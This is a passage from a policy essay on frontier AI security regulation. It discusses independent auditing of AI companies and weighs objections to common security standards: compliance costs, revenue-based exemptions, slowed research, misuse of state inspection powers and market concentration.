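Auditors whose clients pay them may also hesitate to deliver bad news. The paper's proposed safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might benefit from more auditing. Still, experience with defence contractors and health care supports the paper's central point that self-assessment isn't enough.

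Some outside auditing may begin before any new federal law passes. The Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A company can sign a contract by then, but the audit's value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see.

### Objections to common standards

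Cost is the most common objection. Security has large fixed costs, which burden small companies most. A programme that costs $50 million a year is 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $500 million one. Small health care providers had trouble even completing the risk assessments that US rules required.

Exempting small companies solves that problem but can exempt the developer with the weakest security. SB 53's duty to publish a framework doesn't apply to a company with revenue below $500 million, even if it has trained a frontier model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a much lower revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, combined with a threshold of $1 billion in spending on AI development. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on a frontier model but earned only $40 million would be exempt from both. A threshold based on what the model can do would be better, because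 a model's value to a thief doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

Strict standards would also slow research, and Mitch and colleagues warn that this could help foreign competitors who don't have to follow them. The effect depends on how strict the standard is. A government could reasonably begin by requiring the measures that barely slow research, and reserve isolated research systems for models whose theft would be disastrous. A foreign competitor that steals the weights also catches up faster than one that only benefits from slower American research.

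The objection about state power is harder to answer. A government that can inspect AI companies and block their models could use those powers to favour one company, punish a critic or take the technology for itself. Some proposals would also create a new target for thieves. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would force developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing. If that meant handing over the weights, the department would hold several companies' models in one place, and its security would matter as much as theirs. Inspectors can do most of their work on the developer's premises, so a law on weight security has little need to require developers to hand over copies. Written standards and a right of appeal to the courts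 would reduce the risk of the other abuses but not remove it.

Security standards could also concentrate AI in a few companies. If only three or four can afford to comply, they will face less competition, and a government will find them easier to control. Strong security adds to this concentration even without any law, because only the owner can use a model that nobody can steal. But theft is a poor remedy, since it gives the model to whoever is best at stealing, most likely an intelligence service. Governments worried about these companies' power can use competition law or require them to sell access on fair terms, and can do either without weakening security.
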